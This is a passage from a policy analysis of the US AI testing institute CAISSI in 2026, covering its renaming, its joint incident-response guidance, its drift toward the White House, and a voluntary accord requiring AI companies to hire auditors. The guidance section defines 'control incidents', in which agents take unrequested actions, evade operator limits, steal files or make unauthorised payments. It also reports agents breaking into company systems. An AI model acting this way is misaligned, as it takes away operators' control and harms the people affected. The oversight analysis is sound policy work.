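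Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, described the existing definitions as unchanged "for now", and a legal change could still follow. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. That period ended on 28 November. A definition covering only the most capable models could matter a great deal to the institute if Congress wrote it into a law about CAISSI's duties.

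Congress may not adopt the new term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted that it would keep using "artificial intelligence" except for models close to real superintelligence. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Giella found that even federal departments used both terms. The Energy Department, for example, announced a set of awards for Super Intelligence in which six of the 12 science projects had "AI" in their names.

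This order was about terminology, whereas the 2025 renaming came with a list of tasks. It probably affected the testers mainly by making them spend time editing documents. It may also confuse foreign partners, who have to work out that an American "SI agent" is what they call an AI agent.

### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

CAISSI's first major publication under its new name, issued jointly with the NSA and CISA, was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It offers organisations that train or test powerful agents ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Most of the advice adapts ordinary cybersecurity, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can shut it down.

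The document's central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around the limits its operator has set. An agent that steals a file because this seems a convenient way to finish its task meets the definition, but one that a hacker tricks into stealing the file does not, because someone instructed it. The definition also includes harm outside computing, such as an agent making payments without permission.

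This guidance deals with loss of control, which Lutnick had not mentioned when he listed the institute's tasks in 2025. The incidents of summer 2026 explain the return of this work much better than the institute's new name does. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and the British institute had published a report on its own accident, so CAISSI would have had good reason to write the guidance under any of its three names.

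The guidance is voluntary. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on the isolated environments where developers test models. It also shows CAISSI working with the NSA, as Budd had requested, although the executive order had given CAISSI no formal role in reviewing new models.

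The last two practices advise companies to notify the government of incidents and share information with the public. CAISSI was recommending this openness to developers while its own reports on their models remained restricted. It could still publish guidance and methods, and in November it released a draft on measuring how much models help people do harm. Its parent agency, NIST, also published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), based on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The halt therefore seems to have covered findings about particular models, especially American ones, rather than all of the institute's research.

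### Closer to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former government officials and did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on the technology's risks.

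CAISSI was still part of NIST, with the same formal reporting line, but it had lost staff and had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The $480 million that The New York Times reported would cover about six years of that British budget.

Some people saw an advantage in the new arrangement because an institute closer to the president might gain prominence and funding. It could also act faster. If testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, a White House official could call the developer's chief executive that afternoon, while a warning that went through NIST and the Commerce Department might take days.

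Critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on these issues. Burns's removal had already shown that the administration's quarrel with one developer could determine who led the institute.

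The critics have the stronger case while the halt on publication lasts. When an institute publishes its results, outsiders may notice if political pressure has changed them. If testers send a private assessment to the White House through an informal channel, a later reader may not learn that an earlier draft was more critical. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring CAISI to give its full results to a committee in confidence, which would not reveal secrets to attackers.

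The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results are public and lead to national standards. The comparison is fair in that drivers and AI users both want to know what they are buying. Unlike crash test results, however, the details of a successful jailbreak may help someone repeat it, so the comparison supports releasing overall results more than every detail.

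The news agency also wrote that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd, a Republican, had asked about them in June, seven weeks before Khanna did.

### Outside auditors

On the day he ordered the change of vocabulary, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He wanted the companies to do "tremendous self-policing". Early in October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group had adopted its charter by the middle of the month. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group.

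The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of its goals. By 31 December each company must create an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies face no penalty for missing a date, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

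The auditors may give the companies' safety work more regular attention than CAISSI can. They could examine internal procedures and records over many months, while government testers often have a few weeks with a model before its release. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, though CAISSI had announced no testing agreement with either. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not one of the six companies in the accord.

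Letting each company hire its own auditor is a weakness. Britain created its institute in 2023 because ministers did not want companies to judge the safety of their own models, and an auditor who needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Accountants have the same problem, but they follow published rules and can face legal consequences for a bad audit, while auditors of frontier models have far fewer rules to follow. CAISSI could help by writing common standards, and its October guidance already recommended that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators. Without such standards, a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before its auditor had examined any models.
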